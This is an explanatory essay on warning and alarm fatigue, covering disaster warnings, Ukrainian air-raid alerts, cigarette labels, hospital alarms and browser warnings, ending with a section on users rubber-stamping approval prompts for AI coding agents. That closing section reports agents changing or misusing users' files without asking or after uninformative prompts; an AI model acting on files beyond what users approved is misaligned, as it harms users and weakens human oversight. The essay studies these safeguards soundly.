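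They also point out that repetition often helps during an emergency. People rarely act on the first warning they hear. They turn on the news or phone relatives, and may wait for a second or third official message. While they are still checking, they can easily seem to be ignoring the warning. After Mount St Helens became active, most people living nearby checked the radio at least four times a day for weeks. Repetition alone probably hadn't dulled their attention, although the radio was also giving them new information about a volcano they could see was dangerous.

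But Mileti and Peek's claim is much weaker than the word "myth" suggests. They write that false alarms do not always reduce people's response, but also that people will eventually ignore sirens that often malfunction without explanation, which is a cry-wolf effect. Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, makes the same criticism of the disaster researcher John Sorensen, whose statement that the effect does not always occur implies that it sometimes does. Mackie also quotes the psychologist Joseph Reser, who found little evidence of warning fatigue but wrote in the same paper that repeated cyclone warnings can lead to inattention and complacency.

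It therefore matters how often officials explain their false alarms and how well the explanations work. Trainor and colleagues noted that the US Weather Service doesn't routinely announce its false alarms, let alone explain them. Breznitz's experiments also raise doubts about explanations. He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, measured their heart rate and skin response as the time approached, and then cancelled the shock. According to Mackie, volunteers were less afraid of the next threat, and new information about why he had cancelled the first shock did not make the threat credible again. This conflicts with Mackie's later briefing note, which is more hopeful about explanations. However, the experiments measured fear, and people can take shelter from a storm without being very frightened.

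Field studies of earthquake predictions are also divided. Ralph Turner followed residents of Los Angeles County after a series of predictions in 1976 and found they became less sceptical over time, though their sense of urgency declined. Atwood and Major studied reactions to a self-taught climatologist's prediction of an earthquake in 1990. After it failed, people thought less about earthquakes and considered them less of a threat. But an expert panel had already said the prediction had no scientific value, so people had good reason to worry less.

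Evidence of a false-alarm effect was scarce for a long time, so scepticism was more reasonable in 2000 than it is now. Even *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which in 2009 linked false alarms to more tornado deaths, noted how little previous researchers had found.

The town of Carnation, Washington, has had repeated false alarms about a dam, and it is a counterexample to the idea that warning fatigue is a myth. One resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again, she would probably feel a rush of panic but wait to find out whether the alarm was real. She finds the siren so distressing that she leaves town every Wednesday, when the operators test it. She has clearly not habituated to the sound, but she no longer trusts it enough to act at once. She is only predicting what she would do, though her prediction is plausible.

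Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told Mackie that he doesn't consider warning fatigue a myth but thinks people often overstate its risks. In his view, a well-worded warning isn't false just because the danger never arrives, any more than fire insurance is a waste if the house doesn't burn down. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) describes a storm in which a buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres. Whether such a storm floods a particular stretch of coast also depends on the tide and the shape of the shore. A resident whose street stayed dry might therefore think the warning was wrong even if it was sound.

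Sandman expects warnings to lose more trust when they exaggerate how likely a disaster is than when they exaggerate how bad it could be. He also suggests that some fatigue may be useful, because people can prepare too much for rare events. The Black Saturday bushfires in Victoria, Australia, killed 173 people in 2009. If such a disaster happened every 20 years, it would kill about nine people a year on average, and Sandman asks how much disruption to everyone's lives is justified to prevent that. The question is fair when deciding how often to issue warnings, but it gives people little reason to ignore them on the worst days, when the danger is far above average.

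### Bushfire warnings and the different meanings of fatigue

Mackie argues that "warning fatigue" covers several things. Some of the Australians in the thesis sounded habituated. One had driven past the fire-danger billboards so often that they forgot what the signs said. Another described a cry-wolf effect, in which people leave after the most severe warning, nothing happens, and a few days later they get another one. Others suspected that the authorities issued warnings to protect themselves from blame.

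Mackie then wrote 40 statements covering ten possible components of fatigue, and asked 33 people in bushfire-prone areas how strongly they agreed with each. Answers on five components correlated well enough to be combined into a single measure: distrust of official sources, a sense of being warned too much, experience of false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Worry did not fit with the others, which suggests people can be tired of warnings and still be afraid of fires.

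The 33 people answered the same questions every month from November 2011 to April 2012. Mackie had expected fatigue to grow over the fire season, but the average score fell from 65.7 to 61.0 on a scale from 18 to 126. The fall was statistically significant but small, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, a summary from the research centre that funded the thesis, attributes the high starting score to winter media reports, which had tired people of the subject before the official warnings began. That is possible, but nobody measured fatigue before the winter, so the study has the same weakness that Mackie identified in Dow and Cutter's. The season was also exceptionally wet, so floods were a greater concern than fires and there were fewer fire warnings to tire people.

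The summary also states that fatigue reduced people's attention to warnings. The monthly survey cannot establish this because it measured opinions, not whether people noticed warnings or acted on them. Its results also provide little support for the sceptics, since a season with few fires was a poor test of whether repeated warnings cause fatigue.

Mackie's distinction between types of disaster may be more useful than the scores. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from disasters that follow soon after a warning, such as hurricanes, where people can watch the storm approach and learn within days whether it hit. Bushfire warnings continue for months every year, but 26 years passed between Black Saturday and the previous comparable disaster. Residents therefore hear many warnings without ever seeing such a disaster.

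South Carolina's residents received only two evacuation orders in 1996, so their response is weak evidence of how hospital nurses respond to alarms they hear all day.

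## Whether accurate warnings also wear out

Frequent warnings from a source that is almost always right will keep their force if only false alarms make people respond less, but not if repetition also has that effect. Overload would also affect accurate sources, since a true warning takes at least as long to deal with as a false one.

Most of the warnings covered so far were false or useless, so they can't show whether accurate warnings also wear out. A better test needs frequent warnings of a real and serious danger and a record of what people did, and the war in Ukraine has provided something close to that.

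### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied 3,256 air-raid alerts from March to September 2022. An app developed with government support sounded a loud alarm on people's phones when an alert began in their region. Sirens and social media also announced the alerts. The researchers combined the alert times with anonymous location data from about 17 million mobile devices, roughly 60% of those in the country.

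For each alert, they estimated how far devices moved in every minute from 10 minutes before it to 30 minutes after. Civilians could not have predicted the exact minute of an alert, so their movement just before it shows roughly what they would have done without one. Movement was steady beforehand and rose sharply once the alert sounded, as people hurried to shelter.

This response was strongest from March to June and much weaker from July to September. It declined in both cities and the countryside, though less in the countryside.

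In the early months, fewer casualties followed the alerts that prompted more movement. From this relationship, Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that 1,617 more people would have become casualties if nobody had moved, equal to 45% of the actual number. The estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%, if people would have taken some shelter even without alerts.

University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* incorrectly gives the higher of these percentages as the share of casualties that the response prevented. The figures imply about 3,600 actual casualties and about 5,200 if nobody had responded. The response therefore prevented about 31% of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred, or 26% on the lower estimate.

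Even those shares may be too high. A ballistic missile can land within minutes of an alert, which leaves people little time to move, and it may also kill more of them. Alerts followed by little movement would then have more casualties even if moving saved nobody. For the same reason, it may be too high an estimate that people could have avoided another 8% to 15% of the actual casualties by responding as strongly throughout as they had at first.

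### Testing the explanations

People might have moved less because they had found better ways to shelter. Many Ukrainians follow the "rule of two walls", which means staying indoors with at least two walls between themselves and the outside. They might also have learned that alerts in their area were often false. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested each possibility:

| Explanation | What the data should show | What they showed |
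|---|---|---|
| More people sheltered underground nearby | Phones keep dropping in altitude after alerts | A drop in March and April, but almost none later |
| More people used the rule of two walls | Less decline among people who were away from home or on the move | Almost the same decline |
| People learned that local alerts were often false | Less decline where fewer recent alerts had been false | A similar decline |
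| People tired of the alerts | More decline where people had spent more time under alert in the past three weeks | More decline, though only in the later months |

Van Dijcke and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue was the main cause. The tests make the first two explanations less likely, but they don't rule them out. Someone 100 metres from home may be in an office with a corridor suitable for sheltering. Phones often lose their satellite signal underground, so the people who sheltered best may have been the hardest to observe.

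The data also contained only about 30 location readings per device over nine months, so few people can have been tracked through many alerts. The decline in the average is therefore not direct evidence that the same people responded less over time.

The test of false alarms matters most here because it bears on whether an accurate source avoids warning fatigue. If people had discounted alerts in proportion to the local rate of false alarms, those who got more accurate alerts should have kept responding better. They did not, which is evidence against the simplest version of the cry-wolf effect.

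However, as with tornado warnings, an alert can be accurate for a region and still seem false to nearly everyone in it, especially when regions are as large as Ukraine's, which are larger on average than Wales. Almost everyone received alerts that seemed false, whether their area had more false alarms or fewer, so comparing those areas does not test how people respond to such alerts.

### Was it still worth sheltering?

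People may also have judged that their chance of being hit was too small to justify the trouble of sheltering.

The study's figures roughly indicate that chance. If nobody had responded, there would have been about 5,200 casualties over 3,256 alerts, or 1.6 per alert. In a region of 1.5 million people, each resident's chance of becoming a casualty would have been about 1 in 940,000 per alert. The typical alert lasted an hour, so for someone who values an hour at $5, sheltering would be worthwhile only if becoming a casualty were at least as bad as losing $4.7 million, even if the shelter protected them perfectly.

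This is an average over places with very different risks, and in a city under heavy attack sheltering could easily have been worthwhile. But for many people far from the fighting, staying at home instead of sheltering may have been reasonable. They may have needed a few months to find that out, because in March 2022 nobody knew how much danger people would face during an alert.

The chance of harm may have fallen too. By the last period, Russian forces had stopped advancing or were losing ground in some regions. People 275 kilometres from the front line also responded about half as strongly as people right next to it, which suggests that people took their own risk into account. Van Dijcke and colleagues compared people within the same alert region and assumed that the chance of a bombing varied little inside it, but shorter-range weapons can reach only the places nearer the front.

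But a falling risk does not fully explain the decline. In the last period, people close to the front also responded less, although the danger there was less likely to have eased.

Sheltering probably also became more of a burden over time. An hour in a basement is a minor disruption the first time, but it is harder to bear for someone who has already lost several nights' sleep and a week's wages. People who had spent the most time under alert had lost the most, so we would expect their steeper decline from the growing burden as well as from habituation. The study shows warning fatigue in the broad sense, but it can't show that people had stopped noticing the alerts.

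One result suggests that people had not stopped paying attention to the alerts. The government sometimes issued special nationwide warnings about Russian operations, mainly around public commemorations such as Independence Day. On those days, people responded to ordinary alerts about 50% more strongly than was typical for the period. The increase may partly reflect the novelty of the special warnings or changes in people's movements over the holidays, but people who had tuned out the alerts altogether would not have responded so readily.

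### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence from Ukraine consists mostly of interviews and news reports. They describe people who hear the alerts and decide not to act, and some who seem to have become used to the sound.

In 2024, a Kharkiv resident told the Kyiv Independent that anyone who ran to a shelter at every siren might never leave it. One alert in the city that July had lasted more than two days. The newspaper's *Why some in Ukraine don't seek shelter during air raid alerts* reports that others check messaging channels to see whether their own city is under threat, because sirens sound across the whole country when a certain type of Russian jet takes off.

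By 2026, more Ukrainians were sleeping through night attacks or waiting longer to go to shelters, according to Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026). Frontliner attributes this both to the brain gradually lowering its response and to people learning that most alerts end without an explosion nearby. It gives no figures for how many people ignore alerts, so the size of the change since 2022 is unknown.

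Heeding every alert became much more disruptive in late August 2026, when Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones. Kyiv spent a record 14 hours under alert on August 27. Zoh, Kelm and Garasym (2026), in *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv*, counted 46 alerts in four days. They point out that four one-hour alerts disrupt a day more than one four-hour alert, because people have to stop work, reach a shelter and return each time.

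Between August 27 and the night of September 3, attacks killed 53 people and injured 98 in and around Kyiv, as Doluda (2026) reports in *'Hanging by a thread'*. The city was under alert for an average of nine hours a day. If 4 million people were in the area, each had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of death or injury that week. Heeding every alert would have meant spending about 70 hours in shelters. Few people could do that and keep a job, even if they stayed attentive to the alerts.

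Shelters are often in poor condition too. Ukraine's human rights ombudsman found problems in 93% of more than 1,000 shelters inspected in late 2025, according to UNN's *93% of inspected shelters have deficiencies*. Basements in residential buildings were the worst equipped. A damp or badly protected basement makes heeding an alert more unpleasant and less useful.

A survey on evacuation, based on more than 13,000 interviews with displaced people and others affected by the war, also suggests that people can feel more afraid and still be less willing to act. Shendetska reports in *Only 43% of people are ready to evacuate* that 59% did not feel safe, up 12 points in a year, while the share prepared to evacuate fell by 11 points to 43%. The ombudsman attributed the reluctance to the months that people can spend proving their right to assistance. Leaving home for good is a much bigger decision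 than going to a basement, but numbness to danger does not easily explain this result.

Kyiv has since tried to make its alerts more informative. From September 6, 2026, a yellow alert has meant a drone threat and a red alert has meant missiles or a mass drone attack, according to *В Киеве ввели дифференцированное оповещение о воздушных угрозах* (Воробьева, 2026). Residents can now save their effort for the more dangerous attacks.

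### Warnings on cigarette packs

Cigarette warnings are a purer case, because they are true every time and take almost no effort to read. They are also extremely repetitive, since someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day takes out the pack about 7,300 times a year.

*Impact of graphic and text warnings on cigarette packs* (Borland, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) used annual surveys of smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia from 2002 to 2006, with about 2,000 smokers per country each year and 17,773 people in all. Smokers reported how often they noticed and read the warnings, whether the warnings made them think about harm or quitting, and whether they had put off a cigarette because of them.

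Britain introduced much larger text warnings on cigarette packs in 2003, and Australia replaced text with graphic pictures in 2006. Smokers' reactions increased markedly after the Australian change. But reactions to new warnings, whether text or pictures, partly wore off over the following years. Canada's large picture warnings, introduced in late 2000, kept their effect better than Britain's text warnings did.

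A simple cry-wolf effect can't explain the decline, because the health message had not proved false. Habituation fits well, particularly as stronger warnings kept their effect longer. But smokers may also have stopped reading the warnings because they already understood them. Or the smokers most affected may have quit, leaving the surveys with people who had never responded much. The surveys recruited other smokers to replace those who dropped out, but this would not remove that effect if people who still smoke are generally harder to persuade.

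When they renewed the warnings, both countries also made them larger, and Australia added pictures, so some of the improvement would probably have happened even if smokers had never grown used to the old ones.

A randomised trial gives better evidence that renewed warnings can change behaviour. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, assigned 2,149 American smokers to four weeks of either picture or text warnings on their packs. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking.

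Americans had been seeing text warnings on cigarette packs for decades, and most presumably knew that smoking is dangerous. Showing the danger more vividly, with pictures, still prompted some of them to act. But four weeks is too short to show whether the pictures would also have lost their effect.

### Was pandemic fatigue real?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments worried that people would tire of health advice even though it remained sound. In March 2020, British officials gave this as a reason not to introduce restrictions too early. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Later that year, the World Health Organization's European office used the term "pandemic fatigue" for a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective advice.

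Reicher and Drury (2021) argued in *Pandemic fatigue?* that the idea of fatigue misrepresented the British public. In surveys, more than 90% of people said they were following most of the rules, even after months of restrictions. The main exception was self-isolation, and Reicher and Drury attributed this to a lack of practical and financial support.

Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, provide some support for that explanation. Across 37 surveys, only about 43% of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully, and people in financial hardship were less likely to do so. Someone who can't afford to miss work may break isolation from the first day, before fatigue could play any part.

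The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021). It used survey answers from 238,797 people in 14 countries. Over time, people reported less physical distancing but more mask-wearing.

People cut back on the measure that demanded the most of them and kept up the one that was easy to do and to turn into a habit. If they had simply stopped listening to health advice, they should have cut back on both. Masks also became easier to get, and many governments made them compulsory, so the increase in mask-wearing doesn't prove that people were still paying attention to the advice. But it is evidence against a general fatigue with warnings.

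The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Most people did not give up on the rules, as Reicher and Drury argue, but adherence to the demanding ones did decline, as Petherick and colleagues report. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and people may have exaggerated how well they complied. The danger also rose and fell with each wave of infections, so some of the changes in adherence may have been sensible responses to risk.

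### When people cannot see the harm

In all three cases, people had little chance to learn from experience that the warnings were true. The harm from air raids is terrible but rare for any one person. The harm from smoking takes decades to appear. Someone who breaks isolation may infect a stranger and never find out.

Accurate warnings can lose people's attention because most people who ignore them may come to no harm. Suppose that each time someone ignores a certain warning, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. The chance that they could ignore it 200 times without harm is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Most people would therefore have found it safe to ignore the warning every time, although nearly one in five would have suffered serious harm.

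Telling people about the source's record could correct this, but the smokers show that people can believe a warning and still not act on it. People seem to respond more when they can see the danger for themselves. A psychologist in Odesa told the Kyiv Independent that some residents go to shelters in the days after a major strike on their area, while the destruction is still fresh in their minds.

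## Whether better design or fewer warnings can keep attention

People can stop paying attention even to accurate warnings, so issuers also have to decide how many to send and how to present them. Each remedy they have tried addresses a different suspected cause of warning fatigue.

### Fewer warnings

If people ignore warnings because they are overloaded, they should respond better as soon as fewer arrive. If they ignore them because of false alarms, a cut should help only if it removes mostly false warnings, and only once people notice that the rest are more reliable. If repetition alone is the cause, cutting alarms from 200 a day to 100 might help very little, because attention usually falls most over the first few times a warning appears.

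Hospitals could cut many of their alerts. Doctors in intensive care override about 90% of alerts about drug interactions, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. So for every 100 alerts, doctors accept about 10, seem right to dismiss about 76, and seem wrong to dismiss about 14.

Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, tested whether doctors do better when they get alerts only about high-risk combinations of drugs. In a one-year trial with 9,887 patients, nine Dutch intensive care units switched to such a system in random order. After adjusting for differences between patients and units, the researchers found that patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations after the switch (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Patients also spent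 less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they gave.

This is the best evidence that trimming alerts can improve what doctors do. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a few, so some of the benefit may have come from adding warnings. The trial also can't separate overload from the cry-wolf effect, because doctors in the five units got fewer alerts and a higher share of useful ones at the same time.

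Many hospital programmes report only how many alarms they removed. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) describes a programme where staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Nonactionable alarms fell by 43%, reportedly without compromising patient safety. Wider limits are almost certain to produce fewer alarms, so the drop does not show that nurses responded better to the remaining alarms. Safety is also hard to establish in a small project. In Bonafide's 2017 study, only about 1 alarm in 235 was actionable, so a hospital could silence an important kind of alarm and see no harm for months.

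Hospitals can also program a monitor to wait a few seconds before it sounds, in case the problem passes. From their Helsinki logs, Jämsä and colleagues estimated that a ten-second delay could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms. Lowering the oxygen saturation limit from 90% to 88% could remove up to 30%, and the two changes together up to 55%. But the delay also holds up every true alarm by ten seconds. For emergencies, the delay is worthwhile only if having fewer alarms lets staff reach the remaining ones more than ten seconds sooner, which the researchers could not tell from the logs.

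Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) write in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that nobody yet knows whether cutting alarms that require no action reduces fatigue or improves response. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded that new default settings and a standard training session were not enough to improve alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit.

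*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of doctors and dentists at a Japanese hospital, in which 81% considered the number of alerts excessive and 55% admitted to sometimes dismissing them unread. The hospital then removed about 13,000 alerts a month, including those about "powerful drugs" and those about prescriptions for seven or more drugs, for which it was reimbursed less.

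According to the paper's abstract, prescribing did not change significantly, but in its results the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. Doctors had apparently been heeding some of the alerts they disliked. The researchers saw no harm to patients from the change, but they did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which was the main reason for removing the others.

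### Is it safe to silence alarms?

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, measured what happened to patients when hospitals used fewer alarms. These alarms sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Earlier research had found that 52% of them were false.

Before the trial, a committee of hospital managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost and the sleep they disturbed. They settled on 2 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days, or about 1.5 falls a month on a full 25-bed ward. Eighteen wards in Melbourne then either reduced or tried to eliminate their use of the alarms, starting in randomly chosen months.

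Wards that reduced alarm use had an estimated 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, and wards that tried to eliminate alarms had an estimated 0.90. Neither increase was statistically significant. The upper confidence limit for reduced use was 2.00, just inside the committee's margin, so the researchers concluded that cutting back was acceptable. The limit for wards that tried to eliminate alarms was 3.68, so a worrying increase remains possible there, though patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

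The difference between the conditions was smaller than planned. Wards that were supposed to eliminate the alarms went a month without any in only 29 of 45 cases, because nurses could still use one if they judged it necessary. Allowing this makes sense for patients, but it would have hidden some of the effect of complete removal, whether good or bad. The researchers also did not measure whether nurses answered other alarms faster.

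### Ranking warnings by urgency

Designers can rank a warning lower instead of removing it. Pilots of airliners get warnings for problems that need immediate action, and cautions or advisories for less urgent ones. Hospital monitors use different colours and sounds for different ranks, and American phone owners can switch off some emergency alerts but not national ones. On both the cry-wolf and overload views, ranking should help, because people can trust the top-ranked warnings more and deal with them first.

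The detector described earlier produced 5,094 warnings, of which 99 were true. If a second test marked 200 of them as urgent, including 90 of the 99 true ones, an urgent warning would be right 45% of the time, compared with 2% for all warnings. The other 4,894 would include nine true warnings, or about one in 544. People who heeded only the urgent warnings would miss nine of the 99 dangers, while people who heeded a random half of all the warnings would miss about 50.

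Staff seem to use the ranks. In the Swedish emergency departments, they confirmed high-severity alarms much faster than low-severity ones, even when alarms were frequent. But these departments already ranked their alarms, so their records do not show how staff would have responded without ranks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-hospital studies found tiered alerts feasible, which is much weaker than evidence that they work in general.

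A mistaken ranking can also lead people to miss a danger. Classing track-sensor alarms as minor reduced the burden on Metrorail's controllers, but it also made the faults that led to the fatal collision easier to overlook.

Reminders may help staff respond faster to alarms of every priority. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in an Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. Average response times fell from 43 seconds to 35 for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium-priority and from 13 to 10 for high-priority. Response times did not improve in three comparison units.

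These results are hard to rely on. The researchers did not assign the checklist at random, and the nurses knew someone was observing them. The comparison units also had the same average response time to medium-priority alarms, 56.5 seconds with the same spread, on two days of observation about two weeks apart, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Even if the improvement was real, 15 days is too short to show whether nurses would stop noticing the checklist too.

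An earlier study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, found a similarly modest benefit from a manual for nurses. The share of alarms that nurses responded to effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

### Making people engage with a warning

If repetition dulls attention, a warning has to interrupt the habit of dismissing it. Polymorphic warnings slowed the decline in the app-store experiment but did not stop it. A stronger approach is to keep people from continuing until they interact with the warning.

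The mildest design interrupts people's work with a message. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes an alert about treating sinusitis that first ran without doctors seeing it and then began to interrupt them. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, though most still did not get it. Other supportive care for sinusitis changed little, so a general improvement in treatment probably doesn't explain the rise. People typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert, which is long enough to read a short message.

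Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested more forceful designs in three online experiments in *Your Attention Please* (2013). In the first, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing games saw what looked like a request to install software. The publisher was listed as Microsoft for about half of them and as "Miicr0s0ft" for the rest. An attentive person should have been much less likely to install the software from "Miicr0s0ft".

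Another experiment tested the designs after heavy repetition. Participants had to dismiss as many messages as they could in five minutes. One line of the message showed how many they had dismissed, until it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

The table gives the results for four of the designs. One only highlighted the important text in yellow. Another drew a moving highlight towards the text and made people wait five seconds. A third made people retype the text.

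| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Noticed the changed line at once after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Yellow highlight | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Retyping | 32% | 60% | 74% |

With the plain design, people installed suspicious software almost as often as genuine software. The yellow highlight helped when it was new but was practically useless after heavy repetition, so early results can overstate how well a design works. The delay and the retyping still worked much better than the plain message after repetition.

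About six in ten people with the plain or highlighted message never noticed that it had changed, although the changed message stayed up for as much as half the session and switched to capitals partway through. They had good reason to ignore it, because it had been useless until then and they were trying to work quickly. So the result reflects both habituation and a learned expectation that the message would be useless.

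The experiment had no group that saw the change after only a few messages, so it couldn't measure how much attention people had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such groups. With the plain message, people were about a third as likely to respond to the change after many messages as after a few. Some designs that delayed people also became less effective with repetition. Two designs that forced people to interact with the changing text did not, which suggests that interacting with the text matters more than being made to wait.

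This is strong evidence that repetition doesn't inevitably make a warning useless. But each person took part in only one short session, and over months someone might learn to retype a name as automatically as they once clicked "OK".

Forcing people to engage with a warning can also put them off harmless choices. In the remaining experiment, a game asked for permission to use either a harmless website cookie or every file on the computer. With the plain design, 51% granted the dangerous request and 57% the harmless one. A moving highlight with a ten-second delay cut these to 19% and 24%. People who saw this version were less willing to grant either request, but hardly better at telling the two apart. The groups with the delay had fewer than 40 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

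The extra effort also takes time. A design that made people drag the mouse across the text took them three to four seconds longer even after practice. If each of the 30,000 pop-ups that UCSF's doctors get in a month took four seconds longer, together they would lose about 33 hours a month. That might be worthwhile for overdose alerts, but not for alerts about reimbursement. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital staff suggested that how much an alert interrupts should depend on how critical it is.

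Making people read a warning also doesn't ensure that they heed it. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and then installed the software, 23 could later pick that name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

### Making the safe choice easier

Google took a different approach when it redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The team rewrote the text in simple language and made the safe choice a bright blue button. To continue to the site, users had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. The researchers call this opinionated design because the layout shows users which choice the designers recommend.

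They tested the text and the layout separately on users of Chrome's pre-release versions:

| Text | Layout | Users who heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text raised adherence by only 1.2 percentage points, while the new layout with a grey background added another 26. After Google released this version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Each of these figures covers more than 20 million warnings, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

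The result fits poorly with the sceptics' view that people heed warnings they understand and believe, because users became much more likely to heed a warning that they still did not understand. In a separate survey, 49% of people who read the new text correctly chose someone reading their email, rather than malware, as the danger. That was better than the 38% for Chrome's old text, but no better than guessing between the two answers. Most people also overestimated how much of their data was at risk.

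The redesign may not have made users more attentive either. Someone who clicks the most prominent button without reading will now leave the site instead of entering it. This protects people who have stopped paying attention, so habituation weakens it less than most remedies. But it works only if the designer knows which choice is usually right.

It was doubtful that getting users to heed more certificate warnings made them safer, because so many of the warnings were false, and Felt and colleagues could not tell how often users heeded warnings about real attacks. In the first month after the redesign's release, the share of warnings heeded rose by 25 percentage points, so users turned back about 5 million more times. If 1 in 100 of those warnings was real, the redesign prevented 50,000 dangerous visits and nearly 5 million harmless ones. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how much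 damage an attack does and how easily people can find what they need elsewhere.

Some users may also have switched to another browser or thought they could not continue. The researchers found no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre, though frustrated users do not always complain.

Novelty does not seem to explain the improvement, since adherence held up for months. But most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so their attention had time to recover in between. A nurse who saw the same blue button 100 times a day might soon learn to look for the grey link.

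Chrome's new text made almost no difference, even though it specifically mentioned passwords and credit cards. Yet Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers, reports that people ignore a general warning that a page might harm their computer but pay attention to one that says criminals will try to steal their bank and credit card details. Being specific may help more with malware warnings, where the user has less reason to suspect a mistake.

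### Why organisations warn too much

Organisations send so many warnings partly because people often blame them for staying silent before a disaster, but rarely for giving an unnecessary warning. The same blog complains that many warnings exist to protect whoever issued them.

Hospitals have similar incentives. In the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it helped the hospital comply with regulations or react to a safety incident. An alert that everyone dismisses could therefore satisfy administrators, because it proves the hospital acted.

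The people who add a warning also rarely bear its cost. Suppose a new alert appears 100,000 times a year and takes ten seconds of a doctor's time, worth 50 cents, for a total of $50,000. If it prevents one injury that would have cost $20,000, the hospital overall loses $30,000. But a safety department that is responsible for injuries and not for doctors' time will count only the $20,000 benefit. The loss could be larger, because the new alert may also make doctors less likely to heed others.

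Takizawa and colleagues describe how this happened at their hospital, where departments worked separately and had little feedback from doctors. The alert doctors found most problematic told them they had missed the deadline for a pharmacist to check the prescription. Each department could have had a sensible reason for its own alerts, even though there were too many in total.

Cutting back on warnings is risky for whoever makes the decision. If a manager removes a bed alarm and the patient then falls, the manager may be blamed, even if the alarm would not have helped. In the Melbourne trial, the hospitals' representatives agreed in advance on how many extra falls would be too many, and the researchers checked the number of falls every month. This gave managers a defensible reason to silence alarms and a clear point at which to stop silencing them.

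## Whether people tire of approving what AI agents do

The makers of AI coding agents recently faced the same decision as those hospital managers, because their users were clicking through most approval prompts. A coding agent is a program in which an AI model writes software through a series of actions, such as editing a file or running a command. An approval prompt asks the user to permit the next action.

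Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Some other agents ask less often. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six agents and found that three could change any file in the user's project without asking. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, so a user who leaves all the prompts on may have to answer hundreds.

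Most approval prompts show one line of raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run a setup script, for example, gives the script's name but not what it will do, so a user could read the whole prompt and still not know what they were approving. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). These reports don't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report prompts that worked.

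### What users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March the figure was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3% in about five months. Users may have been paying less attention, but the agent may also have been proposing fewer bad actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

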